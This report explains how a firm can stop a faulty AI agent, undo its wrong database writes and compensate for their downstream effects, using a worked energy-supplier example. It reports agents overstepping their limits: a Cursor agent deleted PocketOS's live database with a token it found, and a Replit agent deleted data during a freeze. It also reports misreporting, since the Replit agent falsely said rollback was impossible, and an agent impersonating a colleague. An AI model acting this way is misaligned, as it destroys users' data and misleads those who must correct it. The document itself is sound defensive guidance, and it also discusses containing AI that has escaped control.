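The supplier should need less evidence to use a stop that costs less. With four reviews a day, the stricter rule would give a false alarm about once a day, and the looser one about once a week. A daily false alarm is tolerable if it pauses tariff changes for an hour and costs £75, but it would be unreasonable to shut down the whole service each time.

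Averages are a poor guide to irreversible actions because a modest expected harm can include a small chance of a very bad outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this problem with a rule for single actions. The agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than a set limit. The supplier could apply the same idea to the whole agent by stopping, at the first credible sign of a fault, any tool that can disconnect a customer, without doing any calculation.

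Fixed thresholds can also be too crude. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes when to warn, pause, roll back or shut down as an open research question, and suggests that thresholds could work better if they adapted to the task's importance and reversibility. However, there is little evidence yet on how to set adaptive thresholds, and they are harder for a tired operator to understand in the middle of the night.

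People may ignore even a clear rule. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots abort only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. This is a good reason to make the least disruptive stop automatic. The best policy for the supplier is probably to pause tariff changes automatically when the audit crosses its threshold, and to stop the whole service only when a person has weighed the harm from stopping against the harm from the errors, or when the errors are doing irreversible harm.

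### Making a stop cheaper

Software engineers call it graceful degradation when a service does less after part of it fails, instead of failing completely. Several measures can help an agent's service do this.

A queue saves customers' requests, but the backlog can take a long time to clear. If 600 changes arrive each hour and the supplier stops writes for seven hours, 4,200 changes will be waiting. An agent that can make 900 changes an hour will then clear only 300 of the backlog an hour, because new requests keep arriving, and will need 14 hours to catch up. Handling the newest requests first would be a mistake for tariffs, although Google suggests it may work better for overloaded web services, where people give up on old requests. If a customer asked for one tariff on Monday and another on Tuesday, handling Tuesday's request first would leave her on Monday's tariff, which she had rejected.

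Staff can handle urgent requests, but only up to a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person. If the work exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The supplier could also send clerks 1% of ordinary changes every day, about six an hour, to keep them in practice. Google gives a similar reason for exercising backup arrangements regularly, which is that code nobody uses often doesn't work.

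A circuit breaker is a program that stops sending requests to a component once the component's failures pass a threshold. After a pause, it usually lets a few requests through to see whether the component has recovered. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives the example of stopping requests after 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, then trying again every 30 seconds.

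Paul and Nandy tested circuit breakers by injecting faults into an AI system with six components. A fault spread to an average of 3.8 components without a breaker and 0.4 with one. They note that the breaker has to monitor output quality as well as error codes. They tested only one system, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

Retrying automatically after 30 seconds suits a slow server, which may well have recovered by then. Faulty instructions don't improve by themselves, so a breaker on the supplier's tariff tool should stay open until a person resets it. The breaker could count changes instead of errors. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a similar design for agents that manage servers. It limits how many changes each agent can make in a given period and uses a breaker that hands repeated failures to a person. If about 50 customers a day normally move to the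 code NIGHT-2 and all the wrong changes use it, a limit of 100 such moves a day would have stopped the supplier's agent soon after noon on Monday.

Downstream systems can also continue with the last known good data, a copy saved before the fault began. This works well for data that changes slowly, such as a price list. But holding Tuesday's bills is better than issuing them from Monday morning's records, because all 2,400 customers whose tariffs the agent changed would then be billed on tariffs they had asked to leave.

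The most lasting measure is to separate the agent from the service it feeds. The home-move page could send its forms to a simple program that stores them until the agent or a clerk collects them, so customers can still submit the form if the agent stops. The agent should also have its own computing power and database connections. In Paul and Nandy's tests, giving each component separate resources cut the proportion of requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%.

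AWS warns against fallbacks that lower quality without notice. Telling customers that their requests are saved but not yet carried out may also keep many of them from phoning.

### Who should be able to stop the agent

A person who sees the fault may not have permission to stop the agent. Perez compares how other industries handle this. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Stopping an oil refinery is dangerous, so the decision needs expertise. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

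The supplier can divide authority in the same way, according to what a mistaken stop would cost:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tariff changes | £75 an hour | Any customer-service employee, or an automatic breaker |
| Read-only mode | £300 an hour, or £1,500 if nobody registers tenants | The operator on call |
| Hold the changed tariff bills | £4,800 | The operator on call, on terms agreed with the billing manager |
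| Full stop | £1,800 an hour or more | The senior manager on call, or the operator if the harm is irreversible |

The supplier should grant these powers before an incident. If the operator finds the fault at 01:00 and can't reach the billing manager until 02:00, that hour costs £28,800 in wrong bills for the existing errors alone. Authority agreed in advance also protects the operator from blame for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, and people who expect blame tend to wait for more evidence. The supplier may have legal duties to keep certain services running, which would limit the powers it can grant.

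The person on call also needs the technical means to act. *The agent runbook your incident commander could not execute* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends narrow emergency powers over permanent broad access. Its main example is a control that can only return an agent to an earlier version of its instructions. The person on call can't use it to write new instructions or connect new tools. Every use alerts the team that normally makes such changes so they can review it.

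Firms still need these arrangements when they use a more capable model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, found that what users can stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how a firm has deployed the agent as well as on the model.

### Containment damage in large AI incidents

Planning for much larger AI incidents involves the same trade-off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Containing one might mean shutting down data centres, communication networks or even power supplies. In the most extreme case, the shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

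Gruetzemacher therefore matches the response to the severity of the incident. Automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly suit accidents such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. They are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would be catastrophic. That decision requires very strong evidence and the highest political authority. These proposals are untested and concern events that haven't happened.

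*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can interrupt the danger without creating a greater one. That assumption is less likely to hold when essential services rely on the system. Lawmakers have occasionally recognised this problem. According to Perez, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

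Gruetzemacher also argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one, because it would do less damage. Backup staff similarly reduce the harm of stopping the agent at the energy supplier. When new tenants depend on the agent to register their meters, read-only mode is worth its cost only if a wrong record does more than £50 of harm. If two clerks are ready to register tenants by hand, the threshold falls to £12.

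## How can the wrong records be restored without losing correct work?

By Tuesday afternoon the energy supplier has stopped the agent's faulty tariff changes and has a list of all 720. Staff have already corrected 60 while dealing with customers, which leaves 660 accounts on the wrong tariff.

The supplier could restore its whole database to its state at 09:00 on Monday, just before the fault began. That would remove all 720 wrong writes, but also the agent's 13,680 correct ones. It would also remove everything that staff and other programs had recorded since then, including the 60 corrections. Customers who paid on Monday would appear to owe money. The database would have no record of the 02:00 bills, so the next bill run might charge the same people again.

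Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *EvoUndo*, using the settings of agents' own software. In each of 300 tasks, they made one change, then a later legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it erased the later change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked all 300 times when the later change was in a different part of the settings, but only 159 times when it was to another item in the same part.

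The supplier should therefore save and restore individual fields where it can. If it saves a customer's whole database row instead, restoring that row could erase a phone number that a clerk added on Monday evening.

### What each tool needs in advance

Firms have several ways to get old data back, and all of them depend on something the firm did before the error.

| Tool | What the supplier must set up first | What it can bring back | Main limit |
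|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | A check before the change becomes final | Anything not yet final | No use afterwards |
| Soft deletion | A delay on every route that can delete | Deleted data, until the delay ends | No help with overwritten values |
| Before-images or versioned tables | Logging, with enough storage | Single fields or rows | Nothing from before the logging began |
| Event log | Software that stores each change as a new entry | A record's full history | Hard to add to an existing system |
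| Point-in-time restore | A base backup and an unbroken archive of logs | The whole database at a chosen moment | Loses all later work if it replaces the live database |
| Separate backup | A copy elsewhere, under another login | The database after a total loss | Loses everything since the last copy |

**Transactions.** A program can cancel all the writes in a database transaction until it commits them, which makes them final, but an agent's tools often commit immediately. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that committed each database update before it replied, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a longer transaction that covers an agent's whole task. The software holds back the agent's changes and any outside effects, such as emails, then checks them together before releasing or discarding them. This would have helped the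 supplier only if the check could detect a wrong tariff.

**Soft deletion** marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while. Railway, a cloud hosting company, does this with volumes, the storage units that hold its customers' databases. As Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the system schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels in that time, the system restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the volume permanently. The delay applies only if the deletion request asks for it, and without it the same code deletes the volume immediately. Soft deletion can't restore the 660 tariffs, because the agent overwrote them instead of deleting them.

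**Before-images and versioned tables.** Once a write has replaced STANDARD with NIGHT-2, the old value can't be recovered from the new one. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore gives every tool three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, one makes the change, and one can reverse it. It clears the saved data once the agent's session commits, which would be too early for an error that nobody notices until the next day.

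A database can also keep old values automatically. In Microsoft's SQL Server, a temporal table saves each earlier version of a row in a history table, along with the period when that version applied. Microsoft says staff can use this to return damaged records to their last good state without backups or downtime. The history covers only changes made after somebody turns the feature on.

The supplier also has to keep the old values for long enough. Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK*, a guide to one of its database tools, explains that staff who want to look back 24 hours must set the retention period to 24 hours beforehand. Even then, a database short of space may overwrite old data early unless staff turn on a guarantee against this. With a 24-hour setting, the supplier's oldest values would start to expire at 09:00 on Tuesday, when somebody noticed the fault. Silent failures often take days to detect,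 so keeping old values for a month seems much safer than keeping them for a day.

**Event logs.** Some systems add each change to an event log instead of overwriting the old value, and the latest entry sets the current tariff. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, the engineer Vanlightly points out that a firm can then retract an error by adding a corrected entry. Staff can still see both the mistake and the correction. But every program has to work this way, so a firm is unlikely to adopt an event log just to prepare for a faulty agent.

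**Point-in-time restore** rebuilds a whole database as it stood at a chosen moment. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does this by starting from a full backup and replaying its log of later changes up to the chosen time. Its method restores every database on the server together, so it can't restore just one table or one customer's records. Microsoft calls point-in-time restore the most widely applicable recovery method for SQL Server, but warns that reconciling the recovered data with later changes is difficult.

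A supplier without before-images can still use point-in-time restore to repair only the wrong records. It can rebuild Monday's database on a separate server while the live one keeps running, then look up the 720 old tariffs in the copy. Some of these may be out of date. If a clerk changed a customer's tariff at 11:00 and the agent overwrote it at 14:07, the 09:00 copy holds the tariff from before the clerk's change. To recover the clerk's value, the supplier would have to replay the log up to 14:06 for that account.

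**Separate backups.** Many firms keep a live replica, a second database that copies every change within moments. A replica protects against a broken server, but it also copies mistaken changes, according to Pigsty, which supplies tools for running PostgreSQL. A replica deliberately kept a few hours behind gives staff a short time to catch an error before it is copied. A backup also has to survive whatever destroys the original, and two incidents involving AI agents tested this.

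### PocketOS and Replit

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, describes what the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, did there on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem, which it decided to solve by deleting a Railway volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. One request, with no confirmation step, deleted the live database in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too.

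The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the deleted database that Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restore took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the delay therefore came before the restore began. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for all its users. The agent's request had gone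 through an old route that deleted the volume immediately and made its backups look unavailable on the control page.

Accounts of the incident differ on whether the data was recovered. Crane first posted that three months of reservations were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) later reported that the data came back "apparently in full", and Railway says the same. But OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still listed "significant data loss" in November. The reports of recovery are more reliable, because Crane wrote the first post before anybody had found the disaster backups.

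Railway has since announced in *Changelog #0288* that deletions through its programming interface now wait 48 hours, as deletions from the control page already did. It also delays deleting the backups. But in December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so customers should keep another copy elsewhere.

A Railway customer had reported the same gap eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether any backup survived. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. Crane got his data back after the chief executive stepped in, but other customers can't count on that. A firm should ask its supplier in advance which backups exist and who can restore them.

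In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the programs the agent builds. During a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had assured him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

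Recovery was already possible because the database company Neon, which stored the data for Replit's projects, typically kept up to seven days of changes. Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the agent. His company, SaaStr, reports that Replit later gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation so that it could suggest a rollback when a user needed one.

Someone in a hurry could misunderstand what Replit's rollback button restores. According to Replit's instructions, a rollback returns a project to an earlier checkpoint and removes every later change, but it doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option. That option covers only the development database. To recover the live data that customers use, staff need a separate point-in-time restore.

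These incidents support keeping backups where an agent's login can't reach them, and rehearsing a restore. They are much less useful as a guide to undoing wrong edits. After a deletion, restoring everything loses little, because nearly all the old data is still correct and little new work arrives while the service is down. At the energy supplier, 95% of the agent's changes were right and staff kept working on the same records for a day, so restoring everything would have erased correct work.

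PocketOS did have a small version of the supplier's problem. Its customers spent part of the weekend working from the three-month-old backup, so the data that Railway recovered didn't include the bookings they made or rebuilt during that time. Somebody had to combine those bookings with the recovered data, but Railway's account doesn't cover how PocketOS did it.

### Restoring only the wrong fields

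For each wrong change, the supplier needs the value before the change (the before-image), the value the agent wrote, and the value in the database now. It can then work through its list as follows.

1. Read the before-image and the agent's value from the log, and the current value from the database.
2. If the current value is still the agent's, and nobody has written to the field since, put back the before-image.
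3. If the current value is different, or somebody has written to the field since, leave it alone and send the account to a person.
4. Record what happened and go on to the next change.

Here is how this works for three accounts:

| Account | Before-image | Agent's value | Current value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | STANDARD | NIGHT-2 | NIGHT-2 | Put back STANDARD |
| 51790 | STANDARD | NIGHT-2 | NIGHT-1 | Send to a person |
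| 60442 | STANDARD | NIGHT-2 | STANDARD | Send to a person |

Of the supplier's 720 wrong tariffs, the method restores 660 and sends 60 to a person. Checking those 60 takes three hours, at three minutes each. Most will need no change, because a clerk has already set the right tariff. But in a case like account 60442, a clerk may have put back the old tariff without doing what the customer asked.

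The repair program has to compare and write in a single step. If it reads the current value first and writes a second later, a clerk could change the tariff in between and lose the change. A conditional update prevents this:

```
UPDATE accounts
SET tariff = 'STANDARD'
WHERE account = 48213 AND tariff = 'NIGHT-2';
```

The last line limits the update to an account that still has the value the agent wrote. If a clerk has already changed that value, the command matches no row and updates nothing.

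Waghmare and Sufi tested conditional updates like this one. The updates restored the old value when later edits had affected only other rows. When someone had since changed the same row, the update matched no rows and the newer value was kept. Each situation had only two trials, and the edits came one after another, so the tests confirm the logic but don't show how it performs on a busy database.

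Comparing values can still go wrong when a person has deliberately chosen the same value as the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly put a customer on NIGHT-2 on Monday afternoon, and she phoned that evening to ask for NIGHT-2. The current value matches the agent's, but it is now correct. If the clerk saved the account again, the time of the last write shows this, which is why step 2 checks for later writes. But if the clerk saw the tariff was already right and saved nothing, her request is recorded only in the call notes. So if a customer has been in touch since the agent's change, the program should also send the account to a person.

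If the agent made two wrong writes to the same field, the before-image of the second contains the first wrong value. The supplier can undo the writes in reverse order or directly restore the before-image of the first wrong write.

Some databases have a built-in tool for undoing chosen transactions. In Oracle's version, staff name the transactions to reverse and choose what should happen if later ones depend on them:

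| Option | What Oracle does when later work conflicts |
|---|---|
| NOCASCADE | Stops with an error and names the first dependent transaction |
| NONCONFLICT_ONLY | Reverses only the rows that don't conflict |
| CASCADE | Reverses the dependent transactions as well |
| NOCASCADE_FORCE | Reverses the chosen transactions and ignores the dependent ones |

Oracle's NONCONFLICT_ONLY option comes closest to the selective method. CASCADE would be a bad choice for the supplier, because it could remove the 60 corrections along with the errors they replaced. Oracle checks for conflicts by row, so it might treat a clerk's later change to a phone number as a conflict with a tariff change on the same account. Comparing individual fields should leave fewer accounts for people to check.

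Other values in the database may also depend on a wrong tariff. For example, a program may have read NIGHT-2 and used it to set the customer's monthly payment. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018), a study of databases under attack, describes how damage spreads this way. Staff therefore have to find every affected transaction before they repair anything, and new ones keep arriving while they look.

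*Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of repair. It can change or cancel a past database command and work out what the data should now be. In the paper's tests, it was between 10.5 and 693 times as fast as rewinding an ordinary database and redoing the later work. The supplier probably doesn't need anything so elaborate, because it can recalculate the monthly payment for all 720 accounts once the tariffs are right.

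### Carrying out the original request

All 720 wrong tariffs began with a customer asking for a change. Putting account 48213 back on STANDARD removes the agent's mistake but also returns the customer to a tariff she asked to leave, so the supplier still has to carry out her request.

Even if the supplier already knows the right tariff, restoring STANDARD before applying it can prevent new errors when the tariff tool uses the customer's current tariff in its calculations. If the supplier instead writes the right tariff directly over NIGHT-2, and NIGHT-2 has an exit fee, the tool might charge the customer for leaving a tariff she never chose.

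The supplier can put the undo and the new change into one transaction, so that no other program reads STANDARD in between. If the new change fails, the transaction also cancels the undo, so the account stays on NIGHT-2 and a person has to deal with it. The new tariff should start on the date the customer requested, because starting it on Tuesday would leave a day at the wrong price.

Some requests are too vague to show which tariff is right. For those accounts, the supplier can put back STANDARD and ask the customer what she meant. STANDARD is a reasonable temporary choice because it was her tariff before the error. If the agent never carried out a request, there is nothing to undo, and staff can process it.

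Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The firm must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or program making the repair must already have permission to restore that state, and nobody outside the firm may have seen or acted on the wrong version. The supplier can meet the first two by preparing, but it can't meet the third for the 510 customers who already have a wrong bill. Those customers will need more than a corrected record.

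### Running the repair safely

A repair program that changes 660 accounts can do as much damage as the agent did. The supplier should start with a dry run, in which the program makes every comparison but writes nothing. The program should report 660 accounts to restore and 60 for people to check. If it reports 3,600, somebody has probably given it a list of all tariff changes instead of only the wrong ones.

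Oracle's tool lets an operator review a repair before making it permanent. It makes the changes and produces a detailed report, then waits for the operator to commit them. Until then, it locks the affected rows, so clerks have to wait to edit those accounts. A large repair is therefore better done in small groups or rehearsed on a copy.

Neon and some other databases can quickly create a branch, a working copy that shares all unchanged data with the original. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Rolling back a private branch is easy because nobody else's work is in it. The supplier could run its repair on a branch, inspect the results, and then run the same program on the live database. The live run still needs the conditional updates, because clerks may have changed some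 accounts since the supplier made the branch.

On the live database, the supplier might repair 10 accounts first, then 50, then the remaining 600. Staff should check all of the first 60 against the customers' requests. If the program makes a mistake on one account in ten, staff have a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first batch and a 99.8% chance by the end of the second. Accounts with a bill due soon should come early in the last batch.

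The program may stop partway through, leaving staff unsure which accounts it finished. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent makes a change but the confirmation gets lost. When agents tried again, they repeated the action in 53% of trials. This happened in every trial of five tasks where the receiving system had no protection against repeats, and in no trial of three tasks where the second attempt only overwrote the first or the database blocked a duplicate. The main tests used small models, but whether a repeat does harm depends largely on the receiving system.

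Setting a tariff to STANDARD twice has the same result as setting it once, so the supplier can safely rerun that part of the repair. But adding a £20 credit twice gives the customer £40. For actions like this, each request needs an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. There were no duplicates in the *UndoBench* tasks where the receiving system supported these keys.

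The repair program should have its own login and save a copy of each record before changing it, so that staff can tell its changes from everyone else's and undo them if necessary. Its log should include the incident number, the old and new values, the reason for each change, and the name of the person who approved the batch. Staff shouldn't delete the wrong tariffs from the history, since they may need them to explain a bill.

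If the supplier's software notifies customers of every tariff change, each customer could get two confusing messages, one for the undo and one for the new change. Staff can pause these notices during the repair and send one clear explanation at the end.

After the last batch, staff should check a random sample of repaired accounts against the original requests. They should also count the accounts that the repair login changed. The total should be 660, minus any that clerks changed during the repair. If it is higher, the program has altered an account that wasn't on its list, and staff can identify it from the saved before-images.

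## What can be done when other systems have already acted on the wrong data?

Suppose that at 06:00 on Tuesday the energy supplier emailed 510 customers bills that used the wrong tariff. It collected 200 of the payments at 08:00 and plans to collect the other 310 on Friday. Restoring the database doesn't remove the emails from customers' inboxes or refund the 200 payments.

The 310 uncollected payments are the most urgent. Staff can cancel them until Friday by changing the payment schedule. After that, each one will need a refund, and some customers may have paid overdraft fees. The supplier should also pause reminders and debt collection on all 510 accounts until staff have corrected the bills.

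### Sorting the effects

An effect is reversible if the supplier can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if the supplier can't erase it but can offset it with a new action, called a compensating action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. If neither is possible, the effect is irreversible.

| Effect of a wrong tariff | Kind | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly payment based on the tariff | Reversible | Recalculate it |
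| A collection due on Friday | Reversible until Friday | Cancel it |
| A bill | Compensable | Issue a credit note and a new bill |
| A payment already taken | Compensable | Refund it, along with any bank charges |
| The email with the bill | Irreversible | Send a correction |
| The customer's decision to leave for another supplier | Irreversible | Apologise and offer her the right tariff |

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use five levels of reversibility to classify the actions of agents that serve airline, retail and telecom customers. The top level covers actions that can be reversed exactly, and the second covers those that can be reversed only under some condition, such as before a deadline. The third covers actions that the firm can offset at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The last two cover actions that use something up for good and those with effects outside the system.

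A person who knows the business assigns the levels by hand, and each action gets a score from 0 to 1. A sequence of actions gets the lowest score of any of its steps, so a bill run that ends with an email scores zero. This score is a useful warning before the run, but afterwards staff need to assess each step separately, because they can still offset the bill and the payment.

### Undoing a chain of steps

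The usual method for undoing a chain of completed steps is the saga, which Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, credit to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. It is meant for tasks that take days or involve several companies, where a single database transaction is impractical. A saga splits the task into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Each step becomes final on its own and has a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps before it, in reverse order:

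*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation because each step either completes or changes nothing.

Suppose the customer with account 48213 asked for the NIGHT-1 tariff, but the agent put her on NIGHT-2, so her bill came to £92 instead of £80.

| Step | What happened | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | The agent changed her tariff from STANDARD to NIGHT-2 | *C*₁: put back STANDARD if the code is still NIGHT-2 |
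| *T*₂ | The billing program issued a £92 bill | *C*₂: issue a £92 credit note |
| *T*₃ | The payment program collected £92 | *C*₃: refund £92 |

If her bank had refused the payment, a textbook saga would have run *C*₂ and then *C*₁. Here all three steps succeeded before anyone discovered the error, so the supplier has to trigger *C*₃, *C*₂ and then *C*₁ itself. It then carries out her original request, with the right tariff, an £80 bill and an £80 payment.

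The reverse order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones. If staff restore STANDARD first and the billing system calculates the credit from the current tariff, the credit will not be £92. The supplier nevertheless repaired its tariffs first, to keep the wrong codes out of the next bill run. That is safe as long as *C*₂ takes the amount from the old bill.

Other programs can read a saga's changes before it finishes. Between the refund and the credit note, the account shows £92 owing, so a collection program might send a reminder. If staff issued the credit note first, the account would show £92 in credit, and a program that pays out credit balances might refund her before *C*₃ refunded her again. The supplier should pause both programs during the repair.

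It can also combine some steps. If staff issue the credit note and the £80 bill together, they need to refund only £12, and the customer doesn't have to pay £80 again.

A saga also needs permission to run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy that authorises an action should also authorise its compensation. The supplier may have disabled the agent's login, so the saga needs another login that can issue refunds. The same paper warns that compensation becomes harder when several agents' actions overlap. For example, another agent may already have given this customer a £12 credit when she complained. A second £12 would overcompensate her, so the repair program has to check for recent credits.

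### When a compensating action fails

Suppose the £12 refund fails because the customer has closed her bank account. The supplier's software first has to work out whether the failure is temporary. *Robust Agent Compensation*, a design for agents that undo their own failed tasks, handles a failed action in this order, according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026):

1. If the error looks temporary, try again after a pause.
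2. If that doesn't work, ask the language model for another way to do it.
3. If that fails too, compensate for the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others.
4. Report the outcome to the model so that it can make a new plan.

If a compensating action fails, the software returns an error. For refunds, the supplier would do better to give the model a short list of alternatives that its finance staff have approved, such as a credit on the next bill or a cheque. A model that invents its own way to pay a customer could easily make another mistake.

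A missing reply is harder to deal with than a refusal, because the refund may have gone through. The program should repeat the request with the same idempotency key, so that the bank pays only once.

The credit note and the tariff repair don't depend on the refund, so the supplier can complete both, record that it owes the customer £12 and pass her case to a person. Stopping the whole saga at the failed refund would leave the wrong bill in force.

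At least one of the three compensating actions will almost certainly fail for a few customers. If each action works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all three will work for 97% of customers. About six of the 200 customers who have paid would need individual attention.

### Tracing the spread

The 510 bills are fairly easy to find, because billing is an obvious user of tariffs. Other programs may have used the wrong values to set a monthly payment, forecast demand or choose customers for a special offer. Database researchers developed a simple rule for finding such effects after an attack, and it works for mistakes too:

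1. Start with the 720 wrong writes.
2. Mark as suspect any later action that read one of the wrong values.
3. Mark everything that those actions wrote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the newly marked values until there is nothing left to add.

Here is part of the result for account 48213:

| Time | Program or person | Read | Wrote | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | Forecasting program | Tariff | Demand forecast | No, it read the old tariff |
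| Monday 14:07 | Agent | Customer's request | NIGHT-2 | The original error |
| Monday 18:00 | Budget program | Tariff | Monthly payment | Yes |
| Monday 20:00 | Clerk | Name | Phone number | No |
| Tuesday 02:00 | Billing program | Tariff, meter reading | £92 bill | Yes |
| Tuesday 06:00 | Email program | Bill | Email | Yes |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Payment program | Bill | £92 payment | Yes |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Reporting program | All bills | Revenue total | Yes |

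A suspect value may still be correct. If the two tariffs have the same daytime price and the customer used no electricity at night, her bill is the same under both. Staff can rerun an ordinary program with the right tariff and compare the results. If the value is the same, they can clear it and anything that is suspect only because of it.

This rule requires detailed logs. If the log shows only that the clerk opened account 48213, her change to the phone number becomes suspect as well. Totals cause a different problem, because one wrong bill makes the revenue report suspect, along with every decision based on it. If the 510 bills are too high by £12 on average, the total is too high by £6,120. The supplier could reasonably correct the report without reviewing every decision that used it.

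The supplier's log also doesn't cover what happens to data after it leaves the company. A bank or a debt-collection agency keeps its own records, and the supplier can only tell it which values were wrong and ask for a correction. The supplier therefore needs a list of everything it sent, with the recipient, the time and a reference number that both companies can look up.

### Why an agent's reads are hard to record

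An agent may itself have read a wrong tariff and acted on it. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, October 2026, for a 2027 journal volume) calls everything a task reads and writes its "state footprint". A billing program reads the same few fields every time, so its footprint is easy to predict. An agent's footprint is determined as it works, because anything in its context, the text that the model receives, can influence what the agent does. This includes search results, earlier messages and other agents' summaries.

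Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent sees through its tools and task instructions. This is safe but flags many changes that the wrong data didn't affect. Suppose an agent handles 120 customers in one long conversation and reads a wrong tariff while serving the tenth. The tariff stays in its context, so every change it makes for the next 110 customers is suspect. If the harness started a new conversation for each customer, usually only one account would be suspect.

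Even a search that finds nothing counts as a read. If an agent looks for an existing refund, finds none and issues one, its decision depended on the empty result. When staff later add a missing refund record, they have to check that decision too.

Some agents also keep notes between conversations. An agent might have noted on Monday that a customer "prefers NIGHT-2". Restoring the tariff doesn't remove the note, and the agent could use it next month to make the same change again. The supplier should search the agent's stored notes as well as the customer database.

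Rerunning the agent is less useful than rerunning a billing program, because the model may give a different answer the second time. Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool response, so that software can replay a task exactly up to the point where it failed. Replaying the task would help staff find the cause, but the log would contain a lot of customers' personal data.

Their experiments show that untracked reads can cause problems even when each agent does its own part correctly. In one coding task, several agents removed an outdated setting from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and one deleted a value that another's code still used. Running the agents in parallel saved about 40% of the time but led to errors like this. When the planner saw the failed run and added the missing dependencies, the task succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running one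 step at a time.

### What the agent's own software can restore

Mraz and colleagues sort an agent's data by where it is stored. Their second category is data stored by the orchestrator, the software that divides work among agents.

| Where the data is | Examples | Can the firm reverse it? | Can the firm recreate it after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent | Context, private files | Yes, from a saved copy | Files, but not the context |
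| In the orchestrator | Task list, progress | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| In external systems | Databases, payment services | If the change is still provisional, and otherwise only by compensation | Only if repeating the action is harmless |

Many products save an agent's context and files so that they can be restored later. Restoring them doesn't affect a bill or a payment. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

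In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question through a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

### Agent systems with undo built in

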